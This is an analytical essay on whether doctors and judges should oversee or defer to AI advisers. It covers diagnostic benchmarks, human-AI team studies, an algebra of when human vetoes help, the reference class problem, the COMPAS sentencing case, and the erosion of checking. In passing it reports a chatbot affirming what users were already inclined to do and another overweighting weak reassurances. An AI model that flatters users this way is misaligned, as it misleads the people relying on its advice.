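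MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the favourite, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case in tests and visits. With the panel it scored 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184. Most of the accuracy therefore came from o3 itself, and the panel's clearest contribution was lowering the cost. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

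Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% when Microsoft let them use references. The 2025 paper had reported that the AI scored four times as high as doctors, who got 20%, but its score is only a little over twice as high as that of doctors with references. The doctors were also generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would normally pass to specialists or a team. The study did not include specialist teams, according to EconoTimes.

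A simulated case also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The Gatekeeper answers every specific question correctly in clinical language, whereas real patients may forget to mention a blood-pressure tablet they started last month, or be frightened, embarrassed or in a hurry. In the Oxford trial, a model's success with simulated patients poorly predicted how well real people did with its help. Every journal case also ends in a confirmed diagnosis that somebody thought worth publishing, so these cases can't be used to measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who is merely tired. The researchers kept the 56 newest cases aside while building the system, partly in case models had memorised the older ones, but newer models may have been trained on those 56 as well.

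The scores do not cover treatment or whether patients recovered. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The study should settle some of the doubts about simulated patients, but it will not measure how well doctors perform with the system's advice, because the design keeps the two assessments separate.

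The doctors' 36% and the AI's 83% are scores on the journal's puzzles, not measures of general accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that about 5% of American outpatients, or some 12 million adults a year, experience a diagnostic error. A doctor who fails on two thirds of the puzzles may therefore diagnose the great majority of her own patients correctly. The AI's error rate on those patients could also be far lower than 17%, or higher if they describe their symptoms badly.

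Other studies disagree about how useful models are early in a case. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. It concludes that such models may be most useful as a second opinion when little information is available. But HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes research by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at producing the differential, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to choose tests, so a model that omits the right condition early on can lead them to order the wrong tests, even if it would have recognised the disease later.

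Besides diagnosing patients, doctors have to decide what to do for them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recommend the right actions, using 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. At least three doctors rated the benefit and harm of each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases got a plan that could cause severe harm if followed as written. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model's plans.

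More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These are hard for oversight to catch, because a doctor who checks each line of a plan for mistakes won't find what was left out. To notice that a blood test is missing, she has to think of the test herself.

### Doctors working with a model

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published the best-known trial of doctors working with a language model. They asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, and randomly chose some of them to use GPT-4 as well. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it without a doctor.

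Far better models have replaced GPT-4, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a test of the technology. It is only partial evidence that doctors reject good advice, though people still cite it as proof. The percentages are marks for reasoning, including the evidence a doctor gave for and against each diagnosis, not the share of cases solved. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, whereas the doctors had no training in how to use it. A doctor who typed in a brief question may never have seen the answer that earned 92%. Like the Oxford participants, the doctors could miss out on good advice by failing to get it from the model as well as by rejecting it.

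*AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later trials with better results for doctors using AI. In a second trial by Goh's group, on decisions about treatment and care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

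Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist doctors each write plans for six of the Stanford cases. The doctors could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI, for the other two. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below many of the AI systems alone. Some doctors hardly used the AI. Scores differed more between cases where doctors did and didn't use AI than between cases where it was and wasn't allowed, but the doctors chose whether to use it, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

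When doctors did use the chatbot, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average. The transcripts contain many appropriate recommendations that doctors received but left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' and GPT-5.4's. The doctors' plans included useful things that GPT-5.4's had missed, but the doctors lost more by leaving out its good recommendations than they gained by adding their own.

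The marking may explain part of this gap. An automated grader checked each plan against a list and tended to count an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a language model writes down but a busy doctor may take for granted and leave out. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by telling both doctors and models to be complete, and the grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. Even so, a plan that loses marks for brevity isn't necessarily worse for the patient.

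The pattern extends well beyond medicine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Fraser (2026) reports in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. The average shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is fairly large. A hospital that compares its doctors' performance before and after it buys an AI adviser may therefore record a real improvement but miss that the adviser would have done better alone.

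When people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI improved performance by nearly half a standard deviation, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people lowered performance by slightly more than that. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to distrust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models. As AI improves, adding people should lower performance on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews.

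Medical screening has produced the strongest evidence that combining experts with AI can help patients. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one read the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

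A trial with 685 colonoscopy patients had a similar result. Software that highlighted possible growths on the screen raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra growths were small. Neither trial tested the AI alone or measured whether fewer people died of cancer. In both, the AI mainly directed specialists' attention to something they could inspect for themselves, which is easier than judging whether a paragraph of advice is sound.

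### When a human veto helps

These experiments mix together what people asked the AI, what they noticed in its answer and what they did about it. A little algebra isolates the decision to accept or override. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the person replaces its answer with the right one with probability *c*. When it is right, she overrides it anyway with probability *f*, the rate of false overrides. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it:

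joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. The veto improves accuracy only if this difference is positive, which means that

*f* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers (*f* = 0.05). If the AI is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, she corrects 100 of its 200 errors and wrongly overrides 40 of its correct answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If the AI is right in 920 cases and her rates stay the same, she corrects 40 of its 80 errors but wrongly overrides 46 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 92% to 91.4%.

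| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with the veto | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Highest *f* at which the veto does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 100 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 50 | 45 | 5.6% |
| 92% | 91.4% | 40 | 46 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 5 | 49.5 | 0.5% |

For this doctor, the veto stops helping once the AI is about 91% accurate. The condition for it to help is easier to remember as *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c*/*f* is how many times more likely she is to override and fix a wrong answer than to override a right one, and *a*/(1 − *a*) is the odds that the AI is right. Her ratio is 10 to 1. This is well above the odds for an AI that is 80% accurate (4 to 1), so her veto helps there. It is slightly below the odds for one that is 92% accurate (11.5 to 1) and far below the odds for one that is 99% accurate (99 to 1),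 so her veto lowers accuracy in both cases.

The formula also bears on Bainbridge's doubt that a person can sensibly overrule a better computer. If the doctor always replaces the AI's answer with her own, their joint accuracy equals hers, so the veto helps only if she is the better diagnostician. But a doctor who is less accurate overall can still help if she overrides selectively, which depends on her ability to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. For example, she may be unable to work out the cause of the dizziness alone, but able to take a blood pressure reading that rules out the AI's explanation.

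The two tasks in Vaccaro's meta-analysis show how much the rates can vary. On the bird pictures, the AI alone was 73% accurate and people using it were 90% accurate, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they wrongly overrode any correct answers. On the hotel reviews, the AI alone was also 73% accurate but people using it were 69% accurate, so they must have wrongly overridden at least 5.5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors.

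The least realistic assumption in this algebra is probably that *c* and *f* stay fixed as the AI improves. A better system's remaining errors may be subtler, which would lower *c*. A doctor who has seen hundreds of good answers may also stop looking closely, and in experiments with deliberately wrong advice, even trained doctors followed some of it. If *c* falls to 0.2 with an AI that is 92% accurate, the veto lowers accuracy unless *f* is below 1.7%. But growing trust should also reduce false overrides, so the net effect isn't obvious in advance. If a doctor approves everything, *c* and *f* are both zero, and paying her salary adds nothing to the AI's accuracy.

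It is also easy to overestimate *c*, because the formula counts an error as corrected only if the person arrives at the right answer. A doctor who spots 70% of the AI's errors and finds the right diagnosis in 70% of those has a *c* of 0.49. The formula also covers only two options, accepting the AI's answer or replacing it, but a real doctor can order a test, call a colleague or ask the patient to come back. A suspicion that may be wrong is still useful if it justifies the time and expense of an extra check.

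### Oversight when the AI is more accurate

If the veto lowers average accuracy, there is a case for removing it. Regulators have already accepted this for some narrow tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that met the US Food and Drug Administration's targets in a trial of 900 patients and now screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist's review. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Overriding correct advice about the dizzy patient's tablet might lead to an unnecessary blood test, while following wrong advice might leave a stomach bleed untreated.

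Suppose that correcting an AI error prevents, on average, *k* times as much harm as a false override causes. The veto then reduces total harm if *f* is less than *k* times the old limit. In the example with an AI that is 92% accurate, the doctor rescued 40 cases and spoiled 46, so the veto breaks even if the errors she corrects are 15% more harmful than the ones she introduces. That condition seems easy to meet in much of medicine. With an AI that is 99% accurate, the errors she corrects would have to be about ten times as harmful, which may be true of a missed heart attack but surely not of most prescription renewals. If doctors mostly correct trivial errors and introduce serious ones, *k* is less than 1 and the limit on *f* is lower than before.

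A hospital can also use the veto more selectively. An AI that is 92% accurate overall might be 99% accurate on the four fifths of cases that are routine and 64% accurate on the rest. If the same doctor reviews every case, accuracy drops to 91.4%, as before. If she reviews only the difficult fifth, accuracy rises to about 95% and she does a fifth of the work. But the hospital first has to identify the difficult cases. If a system could identify its own unreliable answers perfectly, there would be little need for the doctor. A rule for choosing cases can also miss the ones that matter, which was the worry about Utah's renewals.

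The reviewer in the formula need not be human. Wu and colleagues had language models review each other's plans and found fewer harmful errors when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, presumably because their errors overlapped less. A weak reviewer could make a good plan worse, as a doctor can. If another model has a higher *c* and a lower *f* than a tired doctor, it is hard to justify the doctor's veto on accuracy alone.

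The formula treats *a* as known, but someone has to measure it, and a hospital usually has only a figure from the developer or from patients elsewhere. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a deployed system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians had not detected the problem in routine use. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can notice an absurd one, but she can hardly tell that the alerts as a whole are less reliable than the developer claimed.

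An audit can show whether a system is as accurate as it is supposed to be. Suppose a hospital takes 200 recommendations at random from a system that is supposed to be 92% accurate, and follows up each patient to establish the right answer. It should find about 16 errors. If it finds 40, the true accuracy is probably nearer 80%, and our doctor's veto is worth having again. The audit doesn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, because the auditors don't change the decisions they examine. It needs people who can establish the right answer without relying on the AI, and someone with the authority to restrict the system or switch it off when the results are bad.

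Some decisions have no *a* to estimate. The AI may be right that a lower dose would stop the woman's dizziness, but the lower dose may also leave her blood pressure higher and slightly raise her risk of a stroke. The AI can give her the odds, perhaps more accurately than her doctor can. She should decide whether she would rather be steady on her feet or better protected against a stroke, and a record of accurate diagnoses does not qualify anyone to decide for her.

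## Whether an algorithm can judge one individual

A doctor may accept that an AI adviser is right more often than she is and still refuse to leave a decision to it, on the grounds that its advice is based on patients in general and she is treating one person. Psychologists were already arguing about this objection in the 1940s, in relation to prisoners and psychiatric patients. The objection combines several claims that are easy to confuse. Some imply that an algorithm will make mistakes about individuals that a person would avoid, and researchers can check whether it does. Others would hold even if the algorithm never made a mistake.

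### The reference class problem

Suppose the sixty-year-old woman with the dizzy spells asks how likely she is to fall in the next year. Her clinic has records of 1,000 patients who felt dizzy on standing. Within a year 300 of them fell, so her risk seems to be 30%. The clinic also has records of 1,000 women in their early sixties who exercise regularly, as she does. Of these, 120 fell, so her risk seems to be 12%. Both calculations are correct. If the clinic offers balance training to everyone whose risk is above 20%, she qualifies under the first calculation but not the second.

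Women who belong to both groups are a closer match for her, but the clinic has only four, one of whom fell. That is 25%, but with so few women the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1% to about 80%. It need not lie between 12% and 30%, because dizziness may be more dangerous in someone who is often out running. Matching on more facts about her, such as the new tablet, would make the group more like her but also smaller, and eventually empty.

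A reference class is the group of similar cases from which someone takes a probability for one case. The *reference class problem* is that a person belongs to many such groups, with different rates, and the data do not settle which one to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises on every major interpretation of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) argues that in medicine, a doctor who treats a patient's risk as the doctor's own degree of belief still has to decide which facts should shape that belief. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to a condition. The woman's risk is 30% given her dizziness and 12% given her age, sex and exercise, and she may have no risk that is independent of such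 conditions.

More data and better software do not remove the difficulty because, as Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, training a statistical model amounts to finding such groups automatically. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, conclude that models trained on populations cannot provide the certainty that individual diagnosis often demands. Their example is a program that detects 95% of pneumonias on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of patients who don't have it. Among 1,000 patients of whom half have pneumonia, it would flag 475 sick people and 50 healthy ones, so a positive result would be right about 90% of the time. If only 100 of the 1,000 had pneumonia, it would flag 95 sick people and 90 healthy ones, and a positive result would be right about half the time. The same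 positive X-ray is therefore stronger or weaker evidence of pneumonia depending on which group the patient comes from.

But a doctor who reads the X-ray has no certainty either. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an old exchange on this point. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to such critics in 1952 that if every patient were as unique as they claimed, doctors would have no basis for treatment, since all they know comes from earlier patients. A doctor who feels that the dizzy woman isn't the type to fall is also using a reference class, made up of the patients the doctor happens to remember,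 and nobody has counted how many of them fell. Hill's reply doesn't solve the problem of judging one person from what happened to others, but since doctors face it too, it isn't a reason to prefer them to an algorithm.

Roth and Tolbert describe how a hospital that makes thousands of predictions can correct two models that fit the data equally well in every group anyone has checked but often disagree about individuals. Suppose the first model always gives a higher risk than the second for 2,000 patients, with averages of 30% and 12%. These patients form a reference class too, and the hospital can count how many of them fall. Their actual fall rate cannot be close to both averages. If 580 of them fall, or 29%, the second model is wrong about this group, and the hospital can raise its predictions for them. Each correction lowers a model's average squared error by at least a minimum amount,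 and the error can't go below zero, so the process must end with two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that two reasonably good models would need about 800 rounds of correction and at most 34,000 records to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people.

This makes the choice between models much less arbitrary. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that it doesn't give the woman an individual probability. For example, two models that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would agree perfectly but be useless to her.

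Class rates also have a built-in advantage whenever researchers score predictions by their average error. Recht shows this with a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction *q* of a group falls, and that a forecaster gives everyone in it the same probability *p*. If the penalty for each forecast is its squared distance from what happened (1 for a fall, 0 for no fall), the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

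The average penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the dizzy patients, forecasting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, forecasting 12% gives 0.24, and forecasting 0% gives 0.30. In Recht's view, statistical rules therefore beat experts almost by definition when both have the same information and are judged on an average. Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average. That is true, but a patient who can't tell in advance whether she will be an exception has good reason to want the method that is wrong least often. To do better than the method, her doctor needs to know something about her that it leaves out.

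### The broken leg

The classic example of such knowledge is Meehl's broken leg. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table will be wrong unless its designers included broken legs, and they would have had little reason to, because so few professors have one on any given Friday. Countless other facts are also too rare to be worth including. In medicine, leaving out a fact can affect a whole group of patients. Toma and Yusupov describe programs for reading X-rays that wrongly flagged large numbers of children's wrists, because growing bones look different from adult ones. A radiologist who knows that the patient is eight years old expects the difference.

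Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but wanted to count how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one. Suppose the table predicts that Glotz will go on each of 1,000 Fridays, and is right 900 times. An observer overrides it on the ten Fridays when he has a broken leg. She is right every time, which raises the total to 910. She also overrides it on 50 Fridays when he looks tired. Tiredness does matter, since he stays at home on ten of those Fridays, twice the usual rate. But these overrides gain ten correct predictions and lose 40, so the total drops to 880, below the 900 she would have got by always following the table. With a yes-or-no prediction, overriding a rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden, which is true of broken legs but not of most hunches.

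Real experts behave rather like this observer. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a review by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989), concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

All of this concerned formulas with a fixed list of inputs. Meehl remarked in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process whole medical records, as Recht notes. If a nurse has typed "broke her leg on Tuesday" anywhere in the notes, a language model can use that fact, even though no table of past cases has a column for it. The doctor then has an advantage only on exceptions that nobody wrote down. She may have seen the patient grip the desk while standing up, or noticed that the patient's husband answered every question. A system with a camera might detect some of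 these too, so the doctor's advantage, which depends on having information the system lacks, is likely to shrink.

A model that reads free text can also make the observer's mistake. A formula that ignores broken legs also ignores tired looks, but a language model may treat any detail in the notes as a reason to depart from the usual answer. ChatGPT Health seems to have done this with relatives' reassurances, which are weak evidence about how ill someone is. Meehl's demand therefore applies to the model as much as to the doctor. Researchers would need to collect the cases where something in the text led the model to depart from a well-tested formula, and count how many times it was right to do so.

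### Tacit knowledge and practical wisdom

Many professionals would say that their contribution is harder to specify than a broken leg. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that a doctor cures Callias or Socrates, not man in general, so someone with theory and no experience will often get the treatment wrong. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he discussed practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to recognise what a particular situation calls for and act on it. He thought it came only with long experience, so a young person could excel at geometry and still lack it.

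The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against the AI of the 1960s in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). With his brother Stuart, he later described how people progress from following rules to responding to whole situations. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced one goes by the sound and feel of the engine. If programmers ask an expert for her rules, she can recall only the ones she needed as a beginner, so a program built from them will perform like a beginner.

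That was a good argument against programs made of hand-written rules, but it is much weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples and whose developers can't state their rules either. Dreyfus doubted that networks would generalise as people do without a human body and human needs, but this is a prediction about performance, and each new test of a model gives evidence for or against it. People's tacit knowledge isn't always reliable either. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), after careers on opposite sides of this question, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition is trustworthy only where the cues are regular and people can learn from feedback. An anaesthetist gets that feedback within minutes, but a doctor who adjusts doses often gets none.

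Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics. All seven thought that AI should not replace doctors as the main decision-makers. One would feel no self-doubt if the AI disagreed, because "the experiences and values I have, no AI system can reach." Another would feel uncertain. A doctor could have either reaction and be wrong, and seven interviews can't show how common each reaction is.

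In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes a different distinction, between *reckoning* and *judgment*. Computers do reckoning, which is Smith's term for calculation, however powerful. For Smith, judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. A clinician who exercises judgment cares whether a patient's record is true and takes responsibility for finding out. If the chart lists no new medicines but the symptoms suggest one, she asks the patient again.

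Software can reproduce much of this behaviour. Microsoft's diagnostic system chooses its own questions, and developers can train a model to question an inconsistent record. If the model asks questions whenever a good doctor would, its lack of commitment won't raise its error rate, and a patient would be sensible to prefer accurate reckoning to mistaken judgement. Smith's distinction still matters after a mistake, when the patient wants someone to take responsibility for it.

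### What counts as a good outcome

Aristotle thought practical wisdom also involved knowing what is worth aiming at, and no adviser can recommend anything without an aim. Suppose an AI has exactly the right figures for the dizzy woman's choice between a lower risk of falling and a lower risk of stroke. On her current dose, she has a 30% chance of a fall in the next year and a 2% chance of a stroke. On a lower dose, the chances are 20% and 2.5%. If 200 women like her took the lower dose, 20 fewer would fall and one more would have a stroke. The lower dose is better for her only if she considers a stroke less than 20 times as bad as a fall, so an AI that simply recommends it has made that comparison for her.

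Two women with identical risks could reasonably disagree if one lives alone and broke her hip last winter, while the other spent years nursing a mother who had had a stroke. Recht's calculation involves the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the penalty for each kind of error before anyone can work out the best prediction. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines which procedure is best. In a chatbot, the equivalent choice comes from its training, and neither a patient nor her doctor can tell from the answer what that choice was.

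An AI could ask her what she wants, which some doctors don't do. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cited a finding that doctors thought 71% of breast cancer patients regarded keeping the breast as a top priority, when only 7% of patients said so. Asking a few good questions instead of guessing could bring treatment much closer to what patients value. But many people have no settled view about falls and strokes until someone asks, and how the question is asked can influence the view they form. A chatbot that tends to affirm what people are already inclined to do, as ChatGPT did in most conversations about the lottery prize, is poorly suited to finding out whether they would still want to do it after thinking it over.

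Even if a model could predict the woman's considered answer without fail, the prediction would not be her decision, just as a man who always knows how his wife will vote may not fill in her ballot. She can delegate the decision by asking her doctor or a chatbot to do whatever seems best, as many frightened or exhausted patients would. It matters that she chose to delegate it and that she can take it back.

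### The right to be treated as an individual

A patient and her adviser want roughly the same thing, but a court may act against a defendant's interests for the sake of other people, so he has more reason to object to being classed with strangers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the best-known case, that of Eric Loomis, in 2016. According to the judgment, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

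Programs like COMPAS descend from a very simple rule. Recht describes how, in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job, with one point for each factor in their favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The scores predicted reoffending impressively well, but six of those 25 men did not reoffend, and a board that refused parole to the whole group would have kept those six in prison because of how men like them behaved.

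Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to an individualised sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify "groups of high-risk offenders—not a particular high-risk individual". It noted that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. It still upheld the sentence, reasoning that more information helps a judge fit a sentence to the person. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

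This compromise is difficult to follow in practice. The score is worth reading only if it sometimes changes the sentence, and in those borderline cases it is decisive. The trial judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, but a judge who had delegated the decision to the score could sincerely say the same. The state's corrections department also expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases. That allows them to correct for unusual facts that the score misses, but the percentage does not show whether they disagree in the right cases.

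In *We Are All Different*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) defended a view close to the court's. He argued that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, the six harmless men in Burgess's group would have a complaint only if the board had ignored something it could have found out about them. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021) agrees that the right does not forbid statistics and that more personal treatment is not always better. An algorithm can tailor its predictions more finely than a judge can, and the result may simply be a harsher sentence for someone.

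In Jorgensen's account, the right protects a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. Other people's crimes do not weaken a person's claim against bearing extra burdens, however closely he resembles those people. Jorgensen derives three conditions for using a fact as a predictor in criminal law. People must be able to control it, so membership of a violent organisation might qualify but an unstable family background would not. They must also know that the authorities use it. And if using it imposes burdens that people can't avoid, it must bring greater benefits to those same people. Existing tools often fail the first condition. According to Dancy's *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026), parental neglect and experience of domestic violence can both raise a person's risk score.

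Sex is the hardest case for Jorgensen's first condition. Men reoffend more often than women, and the Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS to use sex as a predictor because a tool that ignored it would misestimate the risk for both. Jorgensen's condition rules this out, since people can't control their sex to avoid suspicion. But a tool that left sex out would overestimate the risk for women, and some women would then face tougher treatment because of how men behave. Dropping a predictor still leaves each person in a reference class, but a larger one, whose other members may resemble them less.

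In criminal justice, using fewer and more open predictors may sacrifice little accuracy. Jorgensen reports that COMPAS can use up to 137 facts about a person and is right about 68% of the time, while a rule based only on age and previous convictions did at least as well. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that improving such tools misses the point, because punishing people on the basis of predictions is incompatible with negative retributivism, the principle that nobody should suffer more punishment than they deserve.

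These arguments are weaker in most of medicine. When a doctor uses the dizzy woman's age to estimate her risk of a stroke, the estimate benefits her. The arguments are stronger when a hospital rations care. Roth and Tolbert give the example of a health system that sends nurses to the homes of patients most likely to need readmission. Someone who is not given a visit because similar patients did well is worse off so that others can benefit, and she can reasonably ask why those patients were the right comparison.

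### Who owes the person reasons

Loomis had trouble asking that question because the company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. That let him correct a false answer, but he couldn't argue that the program gave too much weight to a true one, because he didn't know how much weight it gave to anything.

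Some philosophers think the right to individual treatment is really a right to an explanation. Jorgensen discusses Kate Vredenburgh's version, which argues that people need explanations to hold authorities to account and change the rules. An explanation serves this purpose only if the person can understand it and it bears some relation to how the authority actually decided. A plausible rationale that a language model produces after the fact may fail that test. A judge's or a doctor's rationale may fail it too, since people also find respectable reasons for decisions they made on a hunch.

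One advantage of the doctor is that the patient can ask her why the dose changed, dispute the reason, complain to a regulator or sue. If she can reply only that the AI recommended the change, she has said what caused it but hasn't justified it. Some doctors whom Grosser and colleagues interviewed argued that they should remain responsible for decisions because they are legally accountable for them. But legislators can change who is legally accountable, for example by making the hospital or the developer liable. An organisation can investigate a bad outcome, compensate the patient and correct the system for everyone else, and it may do this better than one hurried doctor.

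The patient needs a person or institution that can give her reasons for the judgement and remedy any mistake. This need not be whoever made or checked the judgement. But if the hospital gives her doctor this responsibility without enough time and information to assess the AI's advice, she will be able to blame the doctor and still won't get an explanation.

### What a perfectly accurate model would leave open

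Allport believed that if we knew all the causes at work in a delinquent's life, we could predict his future perfectly, barring accidents. If a model had this kind of information about the dizzy woman and could correctly predict what would happen to her on each dose, the reference class problem would not arise, because the prediction would not depend on a choice of group. The model would also have taken any broken leg into account. Her doctor's tacit knowledge might still help to comfort her, but it could not improve the forecast. These objections therefore concern accuracy, and they weaken as models improve. If some events are truly random, neither the best possible model nor any doctor could give her more than the odds.

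The woman would still have to decide how much worse a stroke is than a fall. Someone would still owe her an explanation if the clinic gave her the dose she had refused.

Even a perfect model would answer only part of the fairness argument. It would correctly identify Burgess's six harmless men, who would be released, and nobody would suffer any longer for what similar people had done. The other nineteen would stay in prison for crimes they had not yet committed. Whether a state may do that is a question about punishment and freedom, and the answer also matters to their future victims. Perfect prediction would not settle Loomis's sentence either. As the Wisconsin court observed, sentencing has aims besides preventing reoffending, including retribution, and a forecast of what a man will do next does not determine what he deserves for fleeing the police.

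So people would still have work to do alongside a perfect adviser, but they would not have to check whether its predictions were right. With today's advisers, somebody has to do that too.

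## Why people stop checking advice that is usually right

People gain less from checking an adviser as it becomes more accurate. A clinician whose AI adviser is wrong one time in five finds mistakes every day, which reminds her why she checks. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, she can check for a week and find none, while her patients wait longer to be seen. Most people respond by checking less, and sometimes that is the right decision.

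### How attention moves to other work

Suppose the dizzy woman's doctor starts using an AI adviser that is right 99% of the time and makes 20 recommendations a day. In the first five-day week, the doctor checks all 100. On average one of them is wrong, but there is a 37% chance that none is (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Either way, she concludes, correctly, that the system is reliable. Checking everything makes her late for her patients, so she starts to check about one recommendation in ten.

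She now checks ten recommendations a week. If she picks them no better than at random, she will see an error about once every ten weeks. In that time the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which about ten are wrong, and nobody checks nine of those. She hears about few of them, so the system seems even better than it is, and checking one recommendation in ten starts to feel excessive.

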